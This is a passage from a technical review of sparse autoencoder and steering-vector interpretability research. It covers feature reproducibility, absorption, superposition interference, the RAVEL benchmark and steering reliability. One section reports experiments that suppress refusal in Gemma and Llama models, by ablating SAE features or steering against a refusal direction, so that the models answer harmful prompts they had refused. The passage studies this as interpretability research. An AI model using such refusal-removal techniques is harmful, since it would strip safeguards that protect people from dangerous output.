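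The researchers then removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Stable features were active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less. Unstable features also responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones responded more to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

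This is good evidence that most of what an SAE captures on ordinary text is reproducible. It is weaker evidence about any particular unstable feature, because a feature that matters only in a rare situation barely affects an average over ordinary text.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not simply noise. Different runs often seem to describe the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose some activations lie evenly around a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives a second dictionary that can do the same, with the same average penalty. The closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine of 0.5, so a researcher would count no feature as shared, although both dictionaries describe the same plane.

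The same effect appeared in artificial data with 80 unrelated features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned similar subspaces in different runs. However, each subspace took up roughly 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so part of the similarity would be expected by chance.

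More data cannot remove ambiguity of this kind. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grow. But the proof requires identifiability, which means that all the dictionaries with the lowest possible loss must contain the same features, up to their order. The circle violates this assumption. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, training on more text reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

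### Training methods that raise agreement

The type of SAE made a large difference in the same study. The table compares SAEs with about the same number of active features:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several levels of sparsity at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
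| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types of sparse autoencoder that reconstruct activations best are the least reproducible, but a small loss in reconstruction can come with a large gain in reproducibility. JumpReLU had only about a third as many unstable features as TopK, and its explained variance was less than one percentage point lower.

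Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. They caution that this method requires several runs and doesn't show that one run could achieve the same result. They also cite proposals to tie the directions to real data, impose an order on the features, and train on text the model generated. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead restricts the SAE's weights during training.

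More agreement between sparse autoencoder training runs makes a feature easier to check, but it doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Every run might learn the same nine combinations of colour and shape, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size gives a *canonical* set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They mainly used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small.

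Their first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information. For example, if a dictionary already contributes the right amount of "blue", adding a second feature for blue doubles it. When adding a feature made the reconstruction worse, the researchers instead used it to replace its closest equivalents in the smaller SAE.

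Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features produced both kinds. By the paper's similarity threshold, 657 of the larger dictionary's features had no close equivalent in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

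Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their features can often be broken down into others. Leask and colleagues showed this with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that reconstructs another SAE's directions instead of a network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and rewrote each of the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary as a sum of about four of its own. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

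The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of each feature unexplained. Training a meta-SAE also favors short descriptions, as it does for any other SAE. The fact that "Einstein" can be written as a sum of simpler features undermines the claim that the larger dictionary has reached the network's basic units, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from those features. Leask and colleagues don't know whether such units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

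### Splitting and absorption

A broad feature in a small dictionary may become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called *feature splitting*. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters. Splitting is fairly harmless when the parts are easy to recognise. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A researcher can use either feature or both.

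They also found a less visible problem, *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on certain examples because a more specific feature has taken over its role. Let the first number in an activation stand for "starts with S" and the second for the word "short". The token "sun" is then (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). The separate dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the absorbing one contains (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71):

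| Token | Strengths in the separate dictionary | Total | Strengths in the absorbing dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly, but the absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty. Its first feature looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short".

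This works only because one feature implies the other. The absorbing dictionary could not reconstruct an input with the activation (0, 1), because it would have to subtract its first direction and strengths cannot be negative. No such input exists, since "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs on four artificial features. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second was active only when the first was, absorption appeared, and the other two features were unaffected.

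The researchers then tested Gemma-2-2B on naming the first letter of a word after seeing a few examples. In one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, feature 6510 identified tokens that start with S fairly well, but it didn't activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", did. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.

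Ablating feature 6510 on the word "short" would have no effect, because the feature's activation there is already zero. The model still uses the first letter of "short", but another feature in the dictionary represents it, so the lack of effect would not show that the model doesn't use the letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds from public collections, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after which the model has moved the information about the letter to another position. Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens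 often had less of it than one trained on 500 million.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by whether its features make sense. In automated versions of this test, a language model reads text on which a feature is active and writes an explanation, and a model then uses the explanation to judge where the feature is active in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights.

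In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The score fell almost to chance when a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector, so it was not simply high for everything.

One possible explanation is that the text itself has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an activation is $2\mathbf{d}_1 + 3\mathbf{d}_2$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

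$$W(2\mathbf{d}_1 + 3\mathbf{d}_2) = 2(W\mathbf{d}_1) + 3(W\mathbf{d}_2),$$

which has the same strengths and new directions. An SAE could then find features that are easy to explain because they come from the text, although the network has learned nothing about them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs, and they don't decide between the two explanations.

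The features still differed between random and trained networks. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score cannot show that SAEs have learned something from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

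Reproducibility may be a better test of SAE features than explanation scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but explanations of the features could still score highly. This comparison covers only one small model, but it suggests that researchers should report both measures.

### Replacement layers that compute something else

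An ordinary SAE describes activations at one point in a network. A *transcoder* is a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model from transcoders that span several layers and uses it to trace individual steps of a language model's computation. The trace explains the original model only if the replacement produces its outputs in the same way as the original.

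Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how it can fail to. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. When Olah made one particular input, $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The original layer processes this input like any other, but using one active feature for it instead of three lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty.

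The original layer and the transcoder give the same output on $\mathbf{p}$, but they can respond differently to an intervention. Suppose the extra feature contributes $\mathbf{p} \cdot \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and no other feature is active. On $\mathbf{p}$, the first three outputs of both are (1, 1, 1). If we lower $x_2$ to 0.5, the original layer gives (1, 0.5, 1), while the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Anyone who traced causes through the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original layer's first output depends on its second input.

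Olah proposes penalizing differences between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian measures how each output responds to each input. In the toy model, this penalty removed the extra feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as very preliminary, and he doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match the layer's Jacobian exactly, because superposition would blur the Jacobian. He also points out that a transcoder can diverge only so much from the model's computation, since it has to predict the true result after every layer. A replacement that writes directly to several later layers could diverge more, for example by representing a two-step computation as two separate one-step computations.

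### Uses that do not need a unique dictionary

Nearly disjoint dictionaries can be about equally good for many practical purposes. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. For one design, only 2% of the features of the SAE trained on 5 million tokens strictly matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million. For the SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did. Yet even the SAE trained on the least data reconstructed activations nearly as well, and it came close on a test of whether ablating the features for one class of text affects mainly that class. Results on other tests, such as removing the model's knowledge of a subject, varied more, but extra data did not consistently improve them. Good results on these tests therefore cannot show that a dictionary contains the network's own features.

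*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. However, the paper's measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable across networks trained with different seeds. A conclusion about how localised an effect is may therefore be more reliable than one about which features produce it.

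Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Some hoped-for uses of SAEs require a complete list, such as examining all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie. If a third of the features in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, a researcher who finds no deception feature in a single dictionary cannot conclude that the model has none.

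## Features that affect several behaviours at once

A feature that appears in every training run may still be less specific than its name suggests. Researchers might call a direction "the French feature" because strengthening it makes a model answer in French, then find that it also makes the answers more formal. Whether this side effect counts against the feature depends on what causes it.

### Three sources of side effects

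One source is a polysemantic neuron, which helps represent several concepts. Suppose a network has two features, $a$ for French and $b$ for formality:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b, \qquad y_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad y_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2).$$

Adding 1 to $h_1$ raises both outputs by 0.5, but the network represents the two features separately, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding (1, 1) raises $y_a$ by 1 and leaves $y_b$ unchanged, so the researcher only has to intervene on a direction instead of a single neuron.

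Pushing one feature along its direction also changes how strongly later layers read any feature whose direction overlaps with it, which researchers call *interference*. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, and a space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other.

In both cases, part of the measured effect belongs to other features because the researcher chose a poor unit. A good unit can also have side effects, because a network may compute something once and use it several times. For example, a feature for plural subjects could control both the verb ("are" instead of "is") and a later pronoun ("they"). If both outputs depend on the same number, no rotation will separate them. The feature is real, but it would be wrong to call it a "verb feature".

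### Three features in two dimensions

The standard account of interference comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They note that the idea of superposition is older, and present their own contribution as a direct demonstration that it occurs in trained networks. Their small networks compress a list of features $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer numbers, $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$, and then try to recover it:

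$$\mathbf{x}' = \max(0,\ W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and each entry of $W^\top W$ measures how much two directions overlap. When many features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important ones and stored them at right angles. When features were rarely active, the networks stored extra ones as overlapping directions. For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

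$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

A later layer can read feature $i$ by computing $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$. Adding $\mathbf{d}_1$ to the activation raises the first readout by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5, because $\cos 120° = -0.5$. The three directions add up to zero, so the changes in the three readouts must also add up to zero, and no intervention in this plane can change one readout alone.

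The network's last step can hide this interference, because it replaces negative readouts with zero. With $\mathbf{b} = 0$, the outputs are:

| Active feature | Intervention | Outputs before | Outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Add $\mathbf{d}_1$ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | Add $\mathbf{d}_1$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| None | Subtract $2\mathbf{d}_1$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Adding $\mathbf{d}_1$ appears to affect only feature 1 when nothing else is active, but it halves feature 2 when that feature is present. Subtracting $2\mathbf{d}_1$ when feature 1 is already absent switches on the other two features. A researcher who tests a feature only on simple inputs, or only at low strength, will therefore underestimate its side effects, and needs to measure both their spread and their consistency.

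Overlap is easier to correct when there are no more features than dimensions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6, but adding (1, −0.75) changes the first readout by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. No such correction exists for the triangle.

### Overlap in higher dimensions

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so each overlap can be much smaller than in the triangle, but there is a limit. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a bound that Welch published in 1974. For $N$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap over all pairs, including each direction with itself, is at least $1/m$.

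It follows that if we push a feature by 1, square the change in each other readout and add up the squares, the total, averaged over all features, is at least

$$\frac{N}{m} - 1.$$

To see why, note that there are $N^2$ pairs, so their squared overlaps add up to at least $N^2/m$. The $N$ pairs of a direction with itself contribute 1 each. Subtracting these and dividing by $N$ gives the result. The last column below shows how large each change would be if the total were spread evenly:

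| Features | Dimensions | Smallest total of squared side effects | Change in each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| 65,536 | 2,304 | 27.4 | 0.020 |

With more dimensions, each side effect is smaller but more features are affected, and the total depends only on the ratio of features to dimensions. The last row has the dimensions of a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. A threshold in a later layer can easily filter out a change of 0.02, but at strength 50 the same overlap changes tens of thousands of features by 1 each.

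The number of affected features also depends on how the network arranges them. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, the minimum total of squared changes is 1. The network could reach this minimum with 20 pairs of opposite directions, and pushing a feature would then change only one other feature, by −1. If it spread the same total evenly, the push would change the 39 other features by about 0.16 each. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks often formed small groups in which each feature interfered with only a few others. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

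Interference also complicates circuit diagrams. In the triangle, a neuron that reads feature 2 also has a connection of strength −0.5 to feature 1, although that connection serves no purpose. A researcher studying a single prompt can ignore connections from inactive features, but to describe the whole network they have to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to analysing the whole model.

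### Measuring specificity with RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes one fact about an entity without changing the others. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the facts are its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

To test a proposed continent feature, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The benchmark combines two scores:

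- *Cause* is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the value from the other entity.
- *Isolation* is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes.

The final score is the average of the two. Doing nothing scores about 50%, because the target attribute never changes but the other attributes are all preserved. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo also scores about 50% if it works perfectly.

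Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama2-7B, using the activation at the last token of the entity's name. They tested each method on new entities and, separately, on new prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Directions from principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
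| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurons chosen by training on swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Directions found by DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions found by DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The sparse autoencoder scored slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. It was small by current standards, with 16,384 features, and a classifier selected its features by how well they predicted an attribute, not by their causal effect. The winning method had an advantage because it was trained on the property the benchmark measures. Trained directions can create effects that the network does not normally produce, so the winning method's higher score is good evidence that it can control Llama but weaker evidence of how Llama stores facts.

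Larger features generally changed the target more often but also disturbed other attributes more. For example, swapping one continent feature changed a city's timezone 62% of the time. Training for isolation mostly separated attributes like these, but it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods.

The country and language of a city may be inseparable because later layers derive the language from the country. If an intervention changes the country of Paris to Japan, those layers may then change its language to Japanese. RAVEL penalises the feature for this side effect, even though it follows from the intended change. The problem is greater for country and continent, since a city's country determines its continent. A feature that changed only the country would leave the model representing Paris as being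 in both Japan and Europe.

That explanation doesn't work for latitude and longitude, since neither determines the other. Huang and colleagues chose them as a weakly correlated pair whose answers have the same form. The two might share a feature or overlap in superposition, or the model might store them separately in a place the researchers didn't search, such as another token. The score doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

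Later studies have reported better results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, found that methods could generally separate country, continent and language, though less well in Llama-3. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted RAVEL for sparse autoencoders and trained a mask to choose which features to swap. Using this version, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a score of 71.7% for one set of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the average of 69.8% for cause and 73.6% for isolation. This is over 20 points higher than the 2024 score, but the two aren't directly comparable because the model and the way of choosing features also changed.

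Reducing feature splitting and absorption does not necessarily make a dictionary's features more specific. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces both, but autoencoders trained with it scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary ones.

### Training dictionary directions apart

If overlap causes side effects, researchers can try to reduce the overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, adding a penalty on the squared overlaps between its directions. They then fixed the directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical word problems. Everything the model computed had to pass through these features. Because fine-tuning changed the model, the experiment tests whether researchers can build a model with more separate features, not how the original Gemma works.

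They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error from interference after an intervention is at most proportional to the total squared overlap. Welch's bound implies that this total is at least 27.4 on average for a dictionary of this size if every feature is in use. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions overlap by only about 0.021, compared with the lowest possible average of 0.020. The penalty can therefore help mainly by separating directions that ordinary training has left unusually similar. It can also help by leaving features unused, and the model trained with the strictest penalty had only about two thirds as many active features.

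The main test used 30 word problems and 12 features for men's first names. In one problem, Mike writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out that he writes 624 pages a year. The researchers switched off the feature for the name in the problem and inserted the feature for another name, in all 3,960 combinations. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise solve the problem as before.

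The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and in 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. To look for side effects, the researchers also measured how much of the original wording the new answer kept, in the original order, and how much the mix of active features differed between the two answers:

| Strength of the penalty | Original wording kept | Difference in active features |
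|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty gave only slightly better results than no penalty, and the two milder ones gave worse results. Miller and colleagues describe the strictest setting as significantly better on both measures, although the 95% intervals for wording overlap. In RAVEL's terms, the experiment is fairly strong evidence that the penalty improves cause and weak evidence that it improves isolation.

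Accuracy was also an easy test of isolation. As the researchers point out, the name doesn't affect the arithmetic, so the model can get the sum right whether it writes about Mike or Jason. A harder test would swap a feature that later steps use, such as the number of friends, and check that only the steps that depend on it change.

The results for names were similar in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. With animals instead of names, the strictest penalty raised the share of answers containing the new animal only from 90.6% to 93.4%.

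### Comparing interventions of equal strength

A weak intervention has few side effects because it does little. To claim fairly that one method is more specific than another, we therefore need to compare them at equal strength. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows that the result of such a comparison depends heavily on how "equal" is defined.

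They tested two ways to suppress refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. One ablated the sparse autoencoder features most similar to a refusal direction. The other, which they call dense, steered against the whole direction. They measured how often a model then gave a harmful answer to prompts it had previously refused. They counted only coherent answers that an automated judge found harmful, and they checked the results with a second judge.

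In Gemma-2-9B, the two methods did equal damage to the model's refusals when the researchers matched them by effect, as one would expect. They then matched the methods by the size of the change to the activations, to find out which had more effect per unit of change. Positive numbers in the table mean that ablating the sparse features produced more harmful answers, in percentage points:

| Relative size of the change | Against steering in every layer | Against steering in the same layer | Against steering in the same layer and subspace |
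|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 | −28.6 | −20.4 |

The sparse features seem more efficient in the first comparison because steering spreads the same total change across every layer, while the ablation concentrates it in layer 20. When the researchers steered only in layer 20, the advantage disappeared and then reversed. It also reversed, except at the smallest size, when they restricted the steering vector to the subspace spanned by the ablated features. The second judge agreed on the direction of these results.

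In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the sparse features had a large advantage over steering in every layer. The researchers did not run the same-layer comparison on these models, so the advantage might disappear there too.

The check for coherence mattered most for strong interventions. When the researchers ablated 3,200 features in Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of its answers were coherent. A person read 30 of the incoherent answers that the judge had classified as harmful, and found that all 30 were degenerate text. When the researchers ablated 1,600 features in Gemma-2-2B in one test, the first judge classified 47.7% of the answers as harmful and coherent, while the second classified only 0.8% that way.

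A single test of side effects can also miss serious damage. Ablating 1,600 random features in Gemma-2-9B lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 69.2% to 68.1%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70.0% to 38.3%.

Side effects also differed between removing a behaviour and adding it. When the researchers amplified the refusal features until the model answered only 30% of harmful requests, its mathematics score fell by 19 points. Steering towards refusal had the same effect on harmful requests but lowered the mathematics score by 3 points.

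Luo and colleagues stress that the size of a change is only a proxy for how local it is. A small change can affect many behaviours if the output is very sensitive to it, while a large change may affect only one behaviour. Their comparison shows which method has more effect per unit of change, and the separate tests of knowledge and mathematics come closer to measuring specificity.

### Side effects and the name of a feature

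A feature can be real even if changing it has side effects. On Woodward's definition, a cause with ten effects is a cause of all ten, even though it falls short of the ideal of one cause for one effect. If intervening on the plural feature changes both the verb and the pronoun, the feature causes both changes.

Calling something "the feature for X" implies that X is what the feature does, which is a stronger claim than that the feature affects X. Side effects can therefore show that the name is wrong even if the feature does affect X. For example, "the feature for plural verbs" is the wrong name if the feature also controls pronouns. A correct description is "the feature for plural subjects, which later layers use to choose verbs and pronouns". This description also predicts that changing the feature might change other words that depend on the subject's number.

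A broader name does not always help. Calling $h_1$ in the network for French and formality "the feature for French or formal text" would hide the fact that the network reads French and formality separately and that a rotation isolates each. If a researcher can find other units that each have only part of the effect, the original unit was probably a mixture. If a thorough search finds none, it becomes more likely that several behaviours share one feature, but this is weaker evidence because the network may store the parts non-linearly or at another position.

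Whether a set of effects belongs together also depends on what the researcher knows. A direction that responds to lemon juice, vinegar and car batteries looks like a mixture to someone who doesn't know that all three contain acid.

Miller and colleagues describe a feature whose name was too narrow. It was automatically labelled as the capacity of aquariums or the number of fish in them, which fitted the word problems where it was active. When the researchers substituted it for the "Mike" feature, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got 624 pages. They also describe it as a feature for the prefix "aqua", which covers both the fish tanks and the superhero.

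In the refusal experiments, by contrast, many features contributed to one behaviour, and no single feature in the dictionary should be called "the refusal feature". Ablating the single feature most closely aligned with refusal raised the rate of harmful answers in Gemma-2-9B to at most 4%, while ablating 800 features raised it to about 17%.

When several behaviours share a feature, a researcher who wants to change only one of them has to intervene after their computations separate, for example by changing the input to the verb's computation and leaving the pronoun's input alone. Finding a cleaner direction for the shared feature will not help. In Llama2-7B, the isolation score for a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a city's attributes may become easier to change separately as the model processes them.

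## Features whose effects differ between similar inputs

A feature with no side effects can still work on one prompt and fail on a near copy of it. Suppose a researcher adds the same steering vector while a model answers three paraphrases of a request, and a politeness score changes by +2, +2 and −1. The average change is +1, so a researcher who reports only the average will conclude that the vector makes the model more polite, even though it made the model less polite on the third paraphrase.

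A larger sample does not solve this. With 300 prompts in the same proportions, the average would still be +1, with a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1.16. The narrow interval would make the effect look dependable, even though the vector would backfire on 100 of the prompts.

### How the same push can raise or lower an output

A feature's effect can depend on the prompt for several reasons. A later neuron may respond only when its input passes a threshold, so the same change to the feature can activate that neuron on one prompt but not on another. An output can also saturate. If a logistic function turns a sum into a probability, adding 2 to the sum raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 when the sum starts at 0, but only from 0.98 to almost 1 when it starts at 4. Other active features can strengthen, block or reverse the effect. A model may also handle similar prompts by different mechanisms,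 for example by recalling a fact for one and copying it from the text for another. A feature that matters for recall would then have no effect when the model copies.

A single neuron with a threshold is enough to produce the three effects above. Let $f$ be the politeness feature and $c$ some other property of the wording, such as how formal the request already is:

$$u = \max(0,\ f + c - 1), \qquad y = 2f - 3u.$$

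Here is what happens when we raise $f$ from 0 to 1 on each paraphrase:

| Paraphrase | $c$ | $u$ before and after | $y$ before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | +2 |
| Second | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | +2 |
| Third | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | −1 |

While $u$ is inactive, each unit of $f$ adds 2 to the output. Once $u$ is active, each further unit changes the output by 2 − 3 = −1. The effect therefore also depends on how much $f$ is raised. On the second paraphrase, raising $f$ by 1 changes the output by +2, but raising it by 4 changes it by 8 − 9 = −1. This can happen without superposition, in which $f$ would overlap with another feature.

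### Steering effects on individual questions

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* as the first study to analyse how much the effects vary between individual examples. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set concerned one behaviour, such as sycophancy, and each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't.

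For each question, they subtracted the score of the answer without the behaviour from the score of the answer with it. They repeated this at seven steering strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the *steerability*. Because the seven strengths average zero, the slope is

$$s = \frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m(\lambda)}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2},$$

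where $m(\lambda)$ is the difference between the two answers' scores at strength $\lambda$. A negative slope means that the vector tends to push the model away from the intended answer.

For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative steerability. Datasets that were hard to steer on average often had two separate clusters of questions, so the average described few individual questions. In some cases, one cluster had positive steerability and the other had negative steerability.

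The formula gives the third paraphrase in the small network a steerability of +0.5, even though every positive push lowers the output. The fitted line slopes upwards because negative pushes lower the output by more. A slope can therefore hide a reversal, so a researcher who plans to use only positive strengths should also check the effect at those strengths.

Tan and colleagues then looked for properties of the questions that predicted the reversals. Each question labelled its answers A and B, and in some datasets the answers were "Yes" and "No". The researchers had balanced these labels when they extracted the vectors, so that a vector would not just encode a letter. Yet the models were easier to steer towards B in one dataset and towards A in another, and usually easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These details explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but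 left most of it unexplained in others.

A steering vector's effect can depend on which letter labels the intended answer, separately from any preference the model has for a letter before steering. Suppose a vector raises the intended answer's score by 3 when that answer is B and lowers it by 1 when it is A. The average effect over a balanced dataset is +1, but swapping the two options reverses the effect's sign without changing the question's meaning. Correcting the model's initial preference for B would not remove this dependence.

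The researchers also changed the instructions around the questions, telling the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually stayed easy to steer under the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. These figures compare whole datasets, so we can't tell from them whether steering has the opposite effect on the same questions each time. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

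### Predicting reversals from the training examples

Braun and colleagues found a similar failure rate when they compared seven kinds of training prompt. They counted a failure whenever adding the vector at strength 1 lowered the intended answer's score relative to the other answer's, so their count does not have the problem with slopes. About a third of all test questions were failures. The share was between 29% and 43% for every kind of training prompt but ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so the choice of behaviour mattered far more than the choice of prompt.

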